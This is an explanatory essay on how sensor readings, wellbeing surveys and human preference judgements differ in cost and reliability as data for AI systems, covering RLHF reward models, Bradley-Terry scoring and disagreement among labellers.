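# Human-preference data and sensor data: what AI systems can learn about wellbeing

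## Sensor readings, reports of feeling and preference judgements

AI systems learn about people from several kinds of data. Sensor data are readings that an instrument takes automatically, such as satellite images, heart rate or air temperature. A self-report is a person's answer to a question about how they feel or how their life is going. A preference judgement is a person's statement that one option, often one of two answers from an AI system, is better than another. Technology companies train health models on sensor data from devices that millions of people wear on their wrists, and they train chatbots partly on preference judgements. Self-reports come mostly from surveys. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

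All three kinds of data are relevant to human wellbeing, in different ways. Sensor readings are far more plentiful because a sensor can keep recording at little extra cost, while each report or judgement takes up someone's time.

### One person, one day

Ruth, an imaginary bus driver, wears a fitness band, takes part in a wellbeing survey and uses a chatbot in the evening. Her band has a light that tracks blood flow under the skin, an accelerometer for movement, a thermometer, electrodes that measure how well the skin conducts electricity, and an altimeter. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a health model from Google, describes two watches with the same equipment. Software condenses the sensors' output into 34 figures a minute, including heart rate, steps, skin temperature and the seconds spent in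 each stage of sleep. Over 24 hours, this produces nearly 49,000 figures without any effort from Ruth, minus those missed while the band charges.

Suppose that at 8.40 her heart rate and skin conductance jump while her step count stays at zero. Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, becomes more active. A near miss at a junction or good news on the radio could have caused the jump, and the band doesn't record which. Some of the 34 figures are also not direct readings. An algorithm infers the sleep stages from movement and pulse.

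Ruth knows what happened at 8.40 and could record it in a diary, listing the day's activities and marking each from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant) as soon afterwards as she can. She gives the morning drive a −2. The diary is one of several formats in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a set of model questions for national statistical offices. In a quicker format, she rates from 0 to 10 how much of the time she felt happy, worried, calm or sad yesterday. The shortest takes about a minute and has three questions, which cover life satisfaction ("Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"), how worthwhile she finds the things she does, and how much pain she has felt over the past week. In the mental-health study that supplied some of the data for Google's model, participants rated five feelings up to three times a day, but only in the first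 and last of its four weeks. A volunteer who filled in all of these forms would give only a few dozen answers for the day.

Ruth asks a chatbot how to approach her manager about fewer early shifts. It shows her two drafts of a letter side by side, and she clicks on the left one. The company now has her request, both drafts and her choice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is better than the alternative on the screen, but both may be bad. Some interfaces also let the user mark how much better one answer is, or replace the comparison with a thumbs up or down on a single answer. None of these records whether Ruth sent the letter, got the later shifts or slept better afterwards, so the company can only infer how her choice relates to her life.

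### What "wellbeing" can mean

Ruth, a bus driver, might be satisfied with her life, have felt miserable on Tuesday, and think her work is worthwhile. The OECD distinguishes life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, and includes all three in "subjective wellbeing". Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life as a whole or some part of it, usually measured as life satisfaction. Affect means feelings and emotional states, typically at a particular time. Eudaimonia, which philosophers often translate as "flourishing", covers the sense that one's activities have purpose, along with feelings of competence, autonomy and growth. Many researchers use "subjective wellbeing" only for life satisfaction and affect, and treat sense of purpose separately.

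Self-reports can measure each of these, because each concerns how things seem to the person. The OECD's guidelines therefore rule out answers from anyone else in the household. But people recall feelings less accurately over longer periods, so the diary and the questions about happiness, worry, calm and sadness go back no further than a day.

Philosophers use "wellbeing" more broadly, to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a good enough diary of Ruth's feelings would come close to recording her wellbeing itself. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. Ruth can say what she wants, but she may not know whether she has it. If she wants loyal friends and doesn't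 know that hers are deceiving her, she will report that all is well and, on this theory, she will be mistaken. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them.

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user whatever experiences she values most, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she is on it. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely to have the experience of doing them. A user of the machine could feel good and give the most positive answer to every question in the OECD's modules, but if Nozick was right, her life would be going badly in ways that no survey of her could detect.

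Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine may be a useful habit of mind rather than evidence against hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example. How much a self-report misses therefore depends partly on whether hedonism is correct.

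Objective accounts also change what sensors can contribute. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* notes that facts about physical health lie beyond a person's experience and desires. If Ruth feels fine while her heart beats irregularly, her band could detect a part of her wellbeing that her answers leave out, though no wrist sensor will do the same for friendship.

### How models use the data

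To train a model to recognise something, developers commonly need labelled examples. A label is a human judgement or verified outcome that the model learns to predict. A month of Ruth's heart rate becomes a training example for depression only once somebody pairs it with a label, such as her score on a depression questionnaire. Narayanswamy and colleagues had unlabelled recordings from five million people and labelled ones from 13,985. They used the labels to set 35 prediction tasks, and they list a laboratory test as the source for only six. The other 29 rely on what participants said about themselves. These include all eight mental-health tasks, where the labels are questionnaire scores or people's own accounts of their diagnoses and medication. A model trained on these labels to detect depression from heart rate therefore learns to predict people's answers, including any errors in them.

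Self-supervised pretraining gets round the shortage of labels by having the model predict missing parts of its own data. Software might hide Ruth's heart rate from two to three in the afternoon, and the model fills the gap using the data around it. The software then compares the prediction with the true readings and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Over millions of days of data, the model learns how pulse, movement, temperature and sleep are related. Developers can then train a small add-on with the few labelled cases they have. According to *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026; EHR stands for electronic health records), wearable signals are almost entirely unlabelled, and self-supervised methods dominate the field because manual labelling is too expensive and too subjective. Chatbots start out in a similar way, by predicting the next word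 of text from the internet. Much of that text is people writing about their own lives, so data other than physical measurements can be plentiful too.

A reward model turns preference judgements into a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a language model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The trained model can score answers that no person has seen. Comparisons work better here than marks out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people's absolute scores are inconsistent.

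In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a chatbot writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues first had the contractors write example answers for the chatbot to imitate. In the final stage, they penalised it for straying too far from that starting point, to stop it over-exploiting the reward model. This stage used 31,000 requests and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. The researchers said they had fitted the system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Developers now also use judgements from AI models, and Lambert notes that nobody outside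 the companies knows the exact mix behind the latest systems.

### Reliability, validity and proxies

Ruth steps on her bathroom scale three times in a row and reads 74 kilograms each time. The scale is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. But she weighs 71 kilograms, and a bent spring adds three to every reading. The scale therefore lacks validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what its user wants it to capture. Weighing herself a thousand times would not help, since the average would still be 74. If the scale were instead unreliable, with readings scattered evenly around 71, averaging many of them would bring her close to her true weight. Likewise, more training data will average out random error but will not reduce a constant bias.

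Survey answers can also be biased. The OECD found that people report higher wellbeing on average over the phone than face to face, and that web surveys tend to produce lower answers than either, though the gap may be small. Questions about income or crime can affect answers to later questions. A constant bias does less harm when the aim is to track change. A scale with a constant error still correctly shows a loss of two kilograms, and a survey that always uses the phone can still show a fall in life satisfaction. Good evidence also suggests that the answers capture something real. According to studies that the OECD cites, dissatisfaction with a job predicts quitting and dissatisfaction with a marriage predicts divorce. An OECD review of the past decade's research reports a consensus that the data are meaningful, even though people differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 10.

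Researchers usually check the reliability of preference judgements by measuring how often different judges agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, whereas two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Higher agreement would not have guaranteed validity, because judges can share biases. Lambert lists several common ones, including a liking for long answers and for answers that flatter the judge. If every judge picked the longer answer, agreement would be perfect, and the reward model would learn to reward length.

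Even an accurate scale measures only weight. If Ruth uses it to find out how healthy she is, her weight is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what she cares about. Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives in this sense. The chatbot is trained to increase a score that stands in for the contractors' choices, and those choices stand in for what would help someone like Ruth. Her wellbeing is one step further removed. Sensor research has a similar chain when pulse stands in for a questionnaire score and that score stands in for depression.

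### Plentiful readings and scarce answers

If sensor readings are plentiful and people's answers about their feelings and preferences are scarce, an AI system may come to know the physical world much better than it knows how people fare. Some writers on AI safety expect this. Pretraining counteracts the imbalance by letting a system learn from a few thousand labels what once required many more. Scarcity of answers may also be only part of the problem. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, by Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, used survey data on over a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Standard statistical models explained surprisingly little of the variation in reported wellbeing, and machine learning did only slightly better in absolute terms. The predictive power of both doubled when the researchers drastically increased the number of things they knew about each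 person.

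## Why a reading is cheap and an answer is costly

Suppose Ruth's fitness band cost $200 and lasts three years. It produces nearly 49,000 figures a day, so it will produce more than 50 million in total, or about 2,700 for every cent of the price. Ruth paid the $200 before the first reading, and each further day of data costs only the electricity to charge the band. Economists call the initial outlay a fixed cost (F) and the cost of one more unit a marginal cost (c). For n units, the average cost per unit is F/n + c.

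Each additional sensor reading costs almost nothing, so the average cost per reading keeps falling as readings accumulate. A survey also has fixed costs, such as writing the questions, but each additional interview is expensive because somebody has to find the person, obtain consent and spend time asking. The average cost of an interview therefore stays above the cost of adding one more, however many people take part.

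### What one more interview takes

Each year the polling company Gallup interviews people in about 140 countries for its World Poll, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by how those people rate their lives. The 2025 poll also included questions about safety, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes how Gallup ran it. Staff first tested the new questions on 90 people in eight countries to see whether they understood them as intended. Translators then put the questionnaire into more than 130 languages, and a second person reviewed each version. Gallup pays for this testing and translation once, however many people it interviews.

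The cost of each additional interview begins with finding someone to answer. In most countries Gallup's interviewers visit homes. Gallup first selects 100 to 125 small areas, with eight or ten interviews in each. At her starting point, an interviewer stands with her back to the entrance, turns right and tries the third household. She may try it up to three times. Once someone agrees, her computer randomly picks one member of the household aged 15 or over. If that person is out, she comes back another day. If that person refuses, she can't interview anyone else in the household and has to start again three households further on.

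The interviewer must also tell the respondent that taking part is voluntary and that he can skip questions or stop, according to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). If he is a minor, she also needs a parent's consent. An interview lasts about an hour in person or half an hour by telephone. A thousand face-to-face interviews, the usual number for a country, therefore take about 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting travel and waiting. Supervisors check a share of the interviews by going along, phoning the respondent back or listening to recordings.

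Refusals greatly increase the work of interviewing. In the 2025 poll, the median response rate was 70% or more in each region of sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly all interviewing was face to face. It was 12% in the United States and Canada and 3% in northern and western Europe, where interviewers telephone people. At 3%, interviewers have to try more than 33,000 people to complete a thousand interviews. Gallup's interviewers try at least five times to reach someone, on different days and at different times.

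*Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) reports that a national survey of health or living standards in a poorer country typically costs $1.5 million to $2 million and covers 2,000 to 20,000 households. That works out to between $75 per household (lowest cost, largest sample) and $1,000 (highest cost, smallest sample). Larger surveys presumably cost more, so $100 to $750 is more likely. These prices date from 2020 or earlier, and wages and fuel prices have since risen.

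Each extra interview also adds less precision than the one before. If about half of a random sample of n people give a certain answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so halving it takes four times as many interviews. The margin is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and 1.5 for 4,000.

Interviewing neighbours saves on travel but makes the sample less informative, because people who live close together tend to resemble one another. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews in each area and ρ measures how similar the neighbours' answers are. With ten interviews per area and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 interviews provide about as much information as 526 interviews with people chosen at random from across the country.

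The World Happiness Report pools three years of answers to reach at least 3,000 people per country without paying for a larger survey. Its 2025 ranking is therefore based partly on how people felt about their lives in 2022, and would understate a sudden fall in a country's wellbeing.

### Days between images, years between surveys

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, *From space to forecast*). Gallup's poll produced 143,459 interviews in all of 2025, and ECMWF gains that many usable observations in less than four minutes. Gallup asks each person more than 100 questions, but even counting 100 answers per interview, the year's total is about 14 million,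 which ECMWF matches in under six hours.

Counts like these are a poor measure of how much anyone learns, because a temperature reading over the Pacific is so different from a person's judgment of their whole life. ECMWF's researchers judge a type of observation by leaving it out and checking whether the forecasts get worse. Nobody can run the same test on a country's happiness, because there is no next-day outcome to compare with a forecast.

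The gap in frequency between satellite images and surveys matters more. Burke and colleagues counted the cloud-free satellite images available in 2010 and 2019 for each of 100 places in Africa and 100 in the United States and the European Union. Between those years, images with a resolution of one to five metres went from several a year to several a week. National surveys of living standards were at least six and a half years apart in half of African nations, while most wealthy countries ran them more than once a year. In some countries, a recession could begin and end before anyone ran a national survey to measure its effect on households.

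Surveys depend on politics as well as money. Burke and colleagues found that less democratic countries survey their people less often, perhaps in part because some autocrats would rather not publicise poor economic progress. Governments and local conditions can also affect what interviewers ask. In 2025 Gallup left out a question about how much the government "cares about you and your wellbeing" in Bahrain, Kuwait, Morocco, Niger, Oman and Saudi Arabia, while satellites still passed over all six countries.

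Survey results also arrive late. Organisations that publish village-level data from household surveys at all usually do so more than a year after the fieldwork. Britain measures wellbeing continuously, but even there, the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) came out in June with life-satisfaction figures for the previous October to December. By contrast, much of ECMWF's satellite data enters its forecasts within hours.

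Researchers train models on satellite images to estimate living standards in the years between surveys. The models work reasonably well for wealth, but they still need survey answers to learn from. Burke and colleagues concluded that images had become abundant and that the largest constraint was probably the shortage of reliable data collected on the ground.

### When people stop answering

Richer countries can afford frequent surveys, but they have more trouble getting people to take part. Britain's Labour Force Survey interviews each selected household about work five times over a year. Its response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. From October 2023 to February 2024, the Office for National Statistics suspended publications based on the survey because it was worried about the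 quality of the data.

The office then offered people larger incentives, took on more interviewers and selected more households. In the first quarter of 2026 the survey had about 80,000 responses, about 4,000 fewer than in late 2019. That total includes people the office could not interview, whose earlier answers it carried forward.

The response rate has recovered much less than the sample size. Of 116,571 eligible households in Great Britain that quarter, the ONS obtained fresh answers from 25.1%, while 45% refused outright and interviewers could not reach 13%. Households also tire of the survey, with a third responding at the first interview and only a fifth at the fifth. The ONS has nearly restored its sample size largely by approaching more households, so each completed interview now takes more work.

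Low response makes a survey more expensive, and it also biases the result if those who decline differ from those who answer, however large the sample. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes an attempt by the ONS to measure this bias. Researchers linked survey records to the payroll data that employers send to the tax authority, then reweighted the respondents so that the number of employees matched. This raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, but made little difference for 2025, after response had improved. McKeown and Ayoubkhani call the work a proof of concept and do not treat the new figures as the true ones.

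Statisticians can check survey estimates of employment against tax records, but they have nothing as direct for checking whether unhappy people avoid surveys. The suspicion is reasonable because the ONS found that unemployed people were overrepresented among those who dropped out of the Labour Force Survey. If they are also less satisfied with their lives than average, their absence makes the country look happier than it is. The problem also affects Britain's wellbeing figures, which come from the Annual Population Survey, because that survey shares much of its design with the Labour Force Survey and becomes less reliable when response falls.

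Surveys often save money by letting one person answer for others in the household. In early 2026, 36.6% of adult answers in the Labour Force Survey were given this way, since people usually know whether a husband or daughter has a job. The OECD's guidelines forbid this for questions about life satisfaction, so an interviewer has to reach each person separately.

Surveys need constant staffing, too. In May 2026 an error left the ONS short of telephone interviewers, which reduced responses for more than five weeks. The office filled the gaps with earlier answers and estimated that the effect on employment figures was minimal. Most people keep their jobs from one quarter to the next, but mood is less stable, so earlier answers about it would be a poorer substitute.

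### The Demographic and Health Surveys

A survey programme also depends on continued funding. Since 1984 the Demographic and Health Surveys, or DHS, have interviewed households in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries, roughly every five years. A typical sample is 5,000 to 30,000 households. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* lists 24 countries for which the programme was the only source behind the United Nations' estimates of maternal deaths.

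The United States paid for most of this through its aid agency, USAID. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract, which should have run from 2024 to 2029, as Devex reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The contract was worth $236.8 million, or about $47 million a year, which is less than a thousandth of the American aid budget. Our World in Data counted 23 countries with surveys under way. In ten of them, interviewers had finished collecting the data but nobody had completed the analysis, so households had given their time for results that might never appear.

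The Gates Foundation gave the programme a three-year emergency grant in July 2025. The grant paid for new surveys in Nigeria and Kenya and allowed the programme to start distributing data again, according to Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues (2026) in *In the wake of USAID cuts*. News came on 23 January 2026 that the programme would continue. Bordelon welcomed this in *Good News* but warned that not every part of the programme had funding. Abdel Ghany and colleagues count 15 ongoing surveys, down from 25 when the programme closed. They object to a return to the old arrangement because they consider it too expensive and too dependent on an American company that controlled access to the data. They would like the countries themselves to take charge.

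The survey questions are mainly about health and living conditions, and hardly any are about feelings. Interviewers record where a household gets its water, what fuel it cooks with and whether it owns mosquito nets. They ask women about births, breastfeeding and contraception, and take measurements such as height, weight and signs of anaemia. Questions about mental health are an optional addition. The cancellation therefore put data on child survival at risk, but very little data on how content parents are.

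Even so, the episode shows that physical facts can be expensive to collect, just as feelings are. A child's death is a physical event, but where the state keeps no register, researchers mostly learn of it by asking the mother. A fact is cheap to collect when an instrument can record it without anyone's help.

### What AI companies pay for preferences

Preference judgements, like interviews, cost money because they take people's time. For each judgement, a person has to read two answers and think about them. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The supplier delivers the judgements in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The buyer and supplier spend the first weeks agreeing on exactly what the workers should look for, and the buyer discards much of the data from that period. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't,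 the buyer may have to keep collecting judgements that it doubts it can use. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that they never used in a finished model.

Preference judgements also lose value as models change. Models differ in how they write, and developers get the most from judgements of answers produced by the model in training or a closely related one. They therefore need new judgements for a new model. For this reason, Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages, sending workers fresh answers as the model changed. Old weather data keeps its value much better. Developers have trained highly successful AI forecasting models on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

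Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that industry-wide spending on human-labelled data in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train leading models. The ratio should be read with caution because it divides the main labelling companies' revenues, which cover all customers and many kinds of data, by the cost of the final training runs alone, leaving out experiments and data-centre construction. Much of the labelled data is also expert answers rather than preferences.

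In their example, the developers of a small model that writes database queries spent $360 on computing. The training data contained 600 high-quality examples, which would have cost $60,000 at an assumed $100 each. Even at a tenth of that price, the data would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing. Choosing between two drafts of Ruth's letter takes less expertise and should cost far less than $100, but as with the database examples, the thousandth one takes about as much work as the first.

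Outsiders can check very little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. OpenAI released the instructions it gave InstructGPT's contractors but later deleted them. Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that he recovered a copy. A government survey comes with a published questionnaire, sample size and response rate, but the public usually has none of these for the preferences behind a commercial chatbot.

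Developers can reduce the cost of human judgements by asking people to rank several answers at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, although these overlap and carry less information than 36 separate judgements. Many newcomers to the field use an AI model's judgements instead of human ones.

A program can supply the label in some tasks. If a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case, a few lines of code can check which of two replies meets the request, and code can also check a sum with a known answer. No such check exists for which draft Ruth's manager would like better, so the judgements that remain expensive are mostly those about tone, kindness and taste.

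A company with a popular chatbot can also ask its users which answer they prefer. Ruth's click on the left-hand draft cost the company almost nothing, and millions of people can do the same. Much as with sensor readings, the company spends a lot on the product and very little on each additional answer. Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, built a business on such clicks. Lambert reports that in 2026 Arena's sales reached a rate of about $100 million a year, some eight months after it began selling evaluations to companies.

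This is the best reason to doubt that human judgements must stay scarce. But clicks are easy to collect because they ask so little of the user. Lambert was shown one pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that the company would have learned very little from a choice between them. Asking Ruth a month later whether the letter had helped would mean finding her again and hoping she replied, which brings back the costs of a survey.

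### Where sensor data is expensive too

Sensor data can be expensive to start collecting, even when each additional reading costs little. Someone has to build and launch a satellite before it returns any readings, and satellites wear out. The European Space Agency's Aeolus, which measured wind from space, lasted four years. Its data improved forecasts, and Modigliani and colleagues say forecasting systems still need more wind information. Countries share the expense of ECMWF partly because few could do the same work alone.

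Some kinds of readings are also scarcer than others. Burke and colleagues found that images with a resolution finer than one metre became only slightly more frequent over Africa between 2010 and 2019, and remained rarer there than over the United States and Europe. Satellite readings also have to be checked against measurements from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft, which reveal when an instrument in orbit has developed a bias.

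Survey answers become cheaper per use when researchers share them. Abdel Ghany and colleagues found more than 9,000 publications based on just over 400 DHS surveys, which is more than 20 per survey. A $2 million survey that supports 20 studies costs $100,000 per study, before counting its use by governments. When a company keeps preference data to itself and discards it with the next model, the cost is never spread across other studies in this way.

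Wearable data is the hardest to share. Pulse and sleep data can reveal illness, pregnancy or a drinking habit, so a company cannot simply publish its customers' recordings. A university that wanted a collection like the one behind Google's health model would have to recruit volunteers, obtain their consent and perhaps buy the bands. It would have to pay these costs again for each new person, although another day of data from someone already wearing a band, like Ruth, costs almost nothing.

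Protecting privacy also makes surveys less useful. Before releasing data, many programmes randomly shift each recorded location, by up to two kilometres in towns and five in the countryside, to make respondents harder to identify. As a result, a researcher who matches their answers to a satellite image may be looking at the wrong village.

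## How much one noisy judgement tells

An answer's value depends on its accuracy as well as its price. Ruth chose the left-hand draft of her letter, but she might have chosen the other one on another evening, if she were tired or in a hurry. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

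Some of these changes of mind may mean that the person had no settled preference. Others are random error, like the scattered readings of an unreliable scale. Averaging removes this error, and statisticians can calculate how many answers that takes.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose drafts A and B have qualities r_A and r_B, on a scale that nobody can observe. A person comparing them perceives each quality with some random error, e_A or e_B, and picks the draft that seems better. She picks A if r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B, or equivalently, if e_B − e_A < r_A − r_B.

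The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The chance that a logistic variable falls below x is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Putting r_A − r_B in place of x gives:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring draft a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. So if A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 88% of the time. Real choices can break this rule. Lambert notes that preferences between complex options are sometimes circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

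Statisticians estimate scores from choices using maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 73 people out of 100 choose draft A, the probability of that result is proportional to P⁷³ × (1 − P)²⁷, where P is the probability that a person chooses A. This is highest when P is 0.73, so the estimated gap between the drafts' scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

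A company usually has only one or a few opinions on each of many thousands of pairs, so it needs a single rule that can score any answer from its text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a simple version. A language model turns the request and the answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for Meta's LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Estimating the weights is then a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In practice, developers usually adjust the whole language model along with the weights.

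Training reduces the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores Ruth's chosen draft at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. These scores give her choice a probability of 43%, so the training algorithm raises the first score and lowers the second. The size of the correction is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.57 here. If the chosen draft had already been three points ahead, 1 − P would be 0.05. A judgement that the model already predicted with high probability therefore changes it very little, which is one reason developers try to choose informative questions.

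### Why the scores have no zero

The formula uses only the difference between r_A and r_B, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Developers therefore have to pick a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the example answers written by their contractors had an average score of zero.

People compare answers to the same request, so the scores inferred from their comparisons also include a different unknown constant for each request. A letter that scores 2 was therefore not necessarily more helpful than medical advice that scores 1. Both of Ruth's drafts might annoy her manager, and no number of comparisons between them would reveal it. People answering a life-satisfaction question at least report a level, on a scale from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction.

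The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently people prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how much it benefits them. If 99 people out of 100 prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, the gap is 4.6. If 60 out of 100 prefer the draft that would get Ruth her later shifts, the gap is only 0.4.

Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer could help, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Weak preferences also seem to be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" judgements so inconsistent when repeated that it tested models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better".

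### What agreement between labellers implies

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that each contractor finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

The solution is p = 0.84. This is higher than the rate at which two contractors agree, because one mistake is enough to make them disagree. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, each of them was right about 87% of the time.

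Information theory measures how much we learn from such a judgement in bits. One bit is what we learn from a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judgement that is right with probability p provides 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. For OpenAI's contractors this is about 0.36 bits, so one judgement removes roughly a third of the uncertainty about which answer is better.

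If each contractor is right with probability p, the majority of three is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 93%. A majority of five is right 97% of the time. Each extra vote on the same pair adds less information than the one before. Three votes on one pair provide 0.70 bits in total, while one vote on each of three pairs provides 1.07 bits.

Rankings have a similar limit. Nine answers can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the 36 comparisons from a perfect ranking contain at most 18.5 bits in total. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together.

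If people's errors are random, they cancel out over thousands of pairs, so a reward model can become more accurate than the people who trained it. But its test score will understate its accuracy, because the test answers contain mistakes too. A perfect model would match a contractor's choice only 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward models matched the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time. If the models' errors were independent of the contractors', the models were right about 83% of the time, roughly as often as one contractor.

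### When neither answer is better

These calculations fail if neither answer is better in some pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 45% of pairs and opinion divides evenly on the other 55%. Two contractors would then agree on all of the 45% and half of the 55%, or 72.5% of pairs, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. On the divided pairs, the majority vote of three contractors would be random. Asking 300 people would measure the split more precisely, but it would not reveal a right answer.

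This also changes what the reward models' 72.4% means. If contractors make independent mistakes, the models could still improve by more than ten percentage points. If opinion is divided on 55% of pairs, no model could do better than about 73%, and OpenAI's were already close to that limit.

A third vote on each pair cannot show which explanation is correct, because both imply that three contractors would be unanimous 59% of the time. A fourth vote can, because votes would split two-two on 11% of pairs if mistakes were independent and on 21% if opinion were divided.

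*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several judgements per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs. They disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting those where everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five judges per pair, judges disagreed in 24%. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person on each side considered their choice significantly better. Many of those disagreements are unlikely to come from careless clicking.

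The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and looked for causes, sometimes finding several for one pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of disagreements in each dataset, while factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, taste and unclear requests appear to explain far more of the disagreement than mistakes do.

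Carefully recruited annotators still disagree. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers hired graduates whose previous clients had approved over 99% of their work. Their agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. One large model, Skywork-Reward, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where the judges agreed, and 76% on pairs where most judges had called a tie. This is partly because developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote is recorded the same way as a four-to-nil vote. Training on every individual vote made the models less confident overall, but they still failed to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

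It is therefore hard to say what share of the labels in any dataset is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 1.4% in one public dataset, 39% in another and 48% in a third. If 39% of labels were wrong at random, each label would carry about 0.035 bits of information, a tenth of the estimate for OpenAI's contractors. But the paper counts every label as either right or wrong, so some of the "faulty" ones may record an unusual taste. It also notes that complex or ambiguous requests attract more disagreement.

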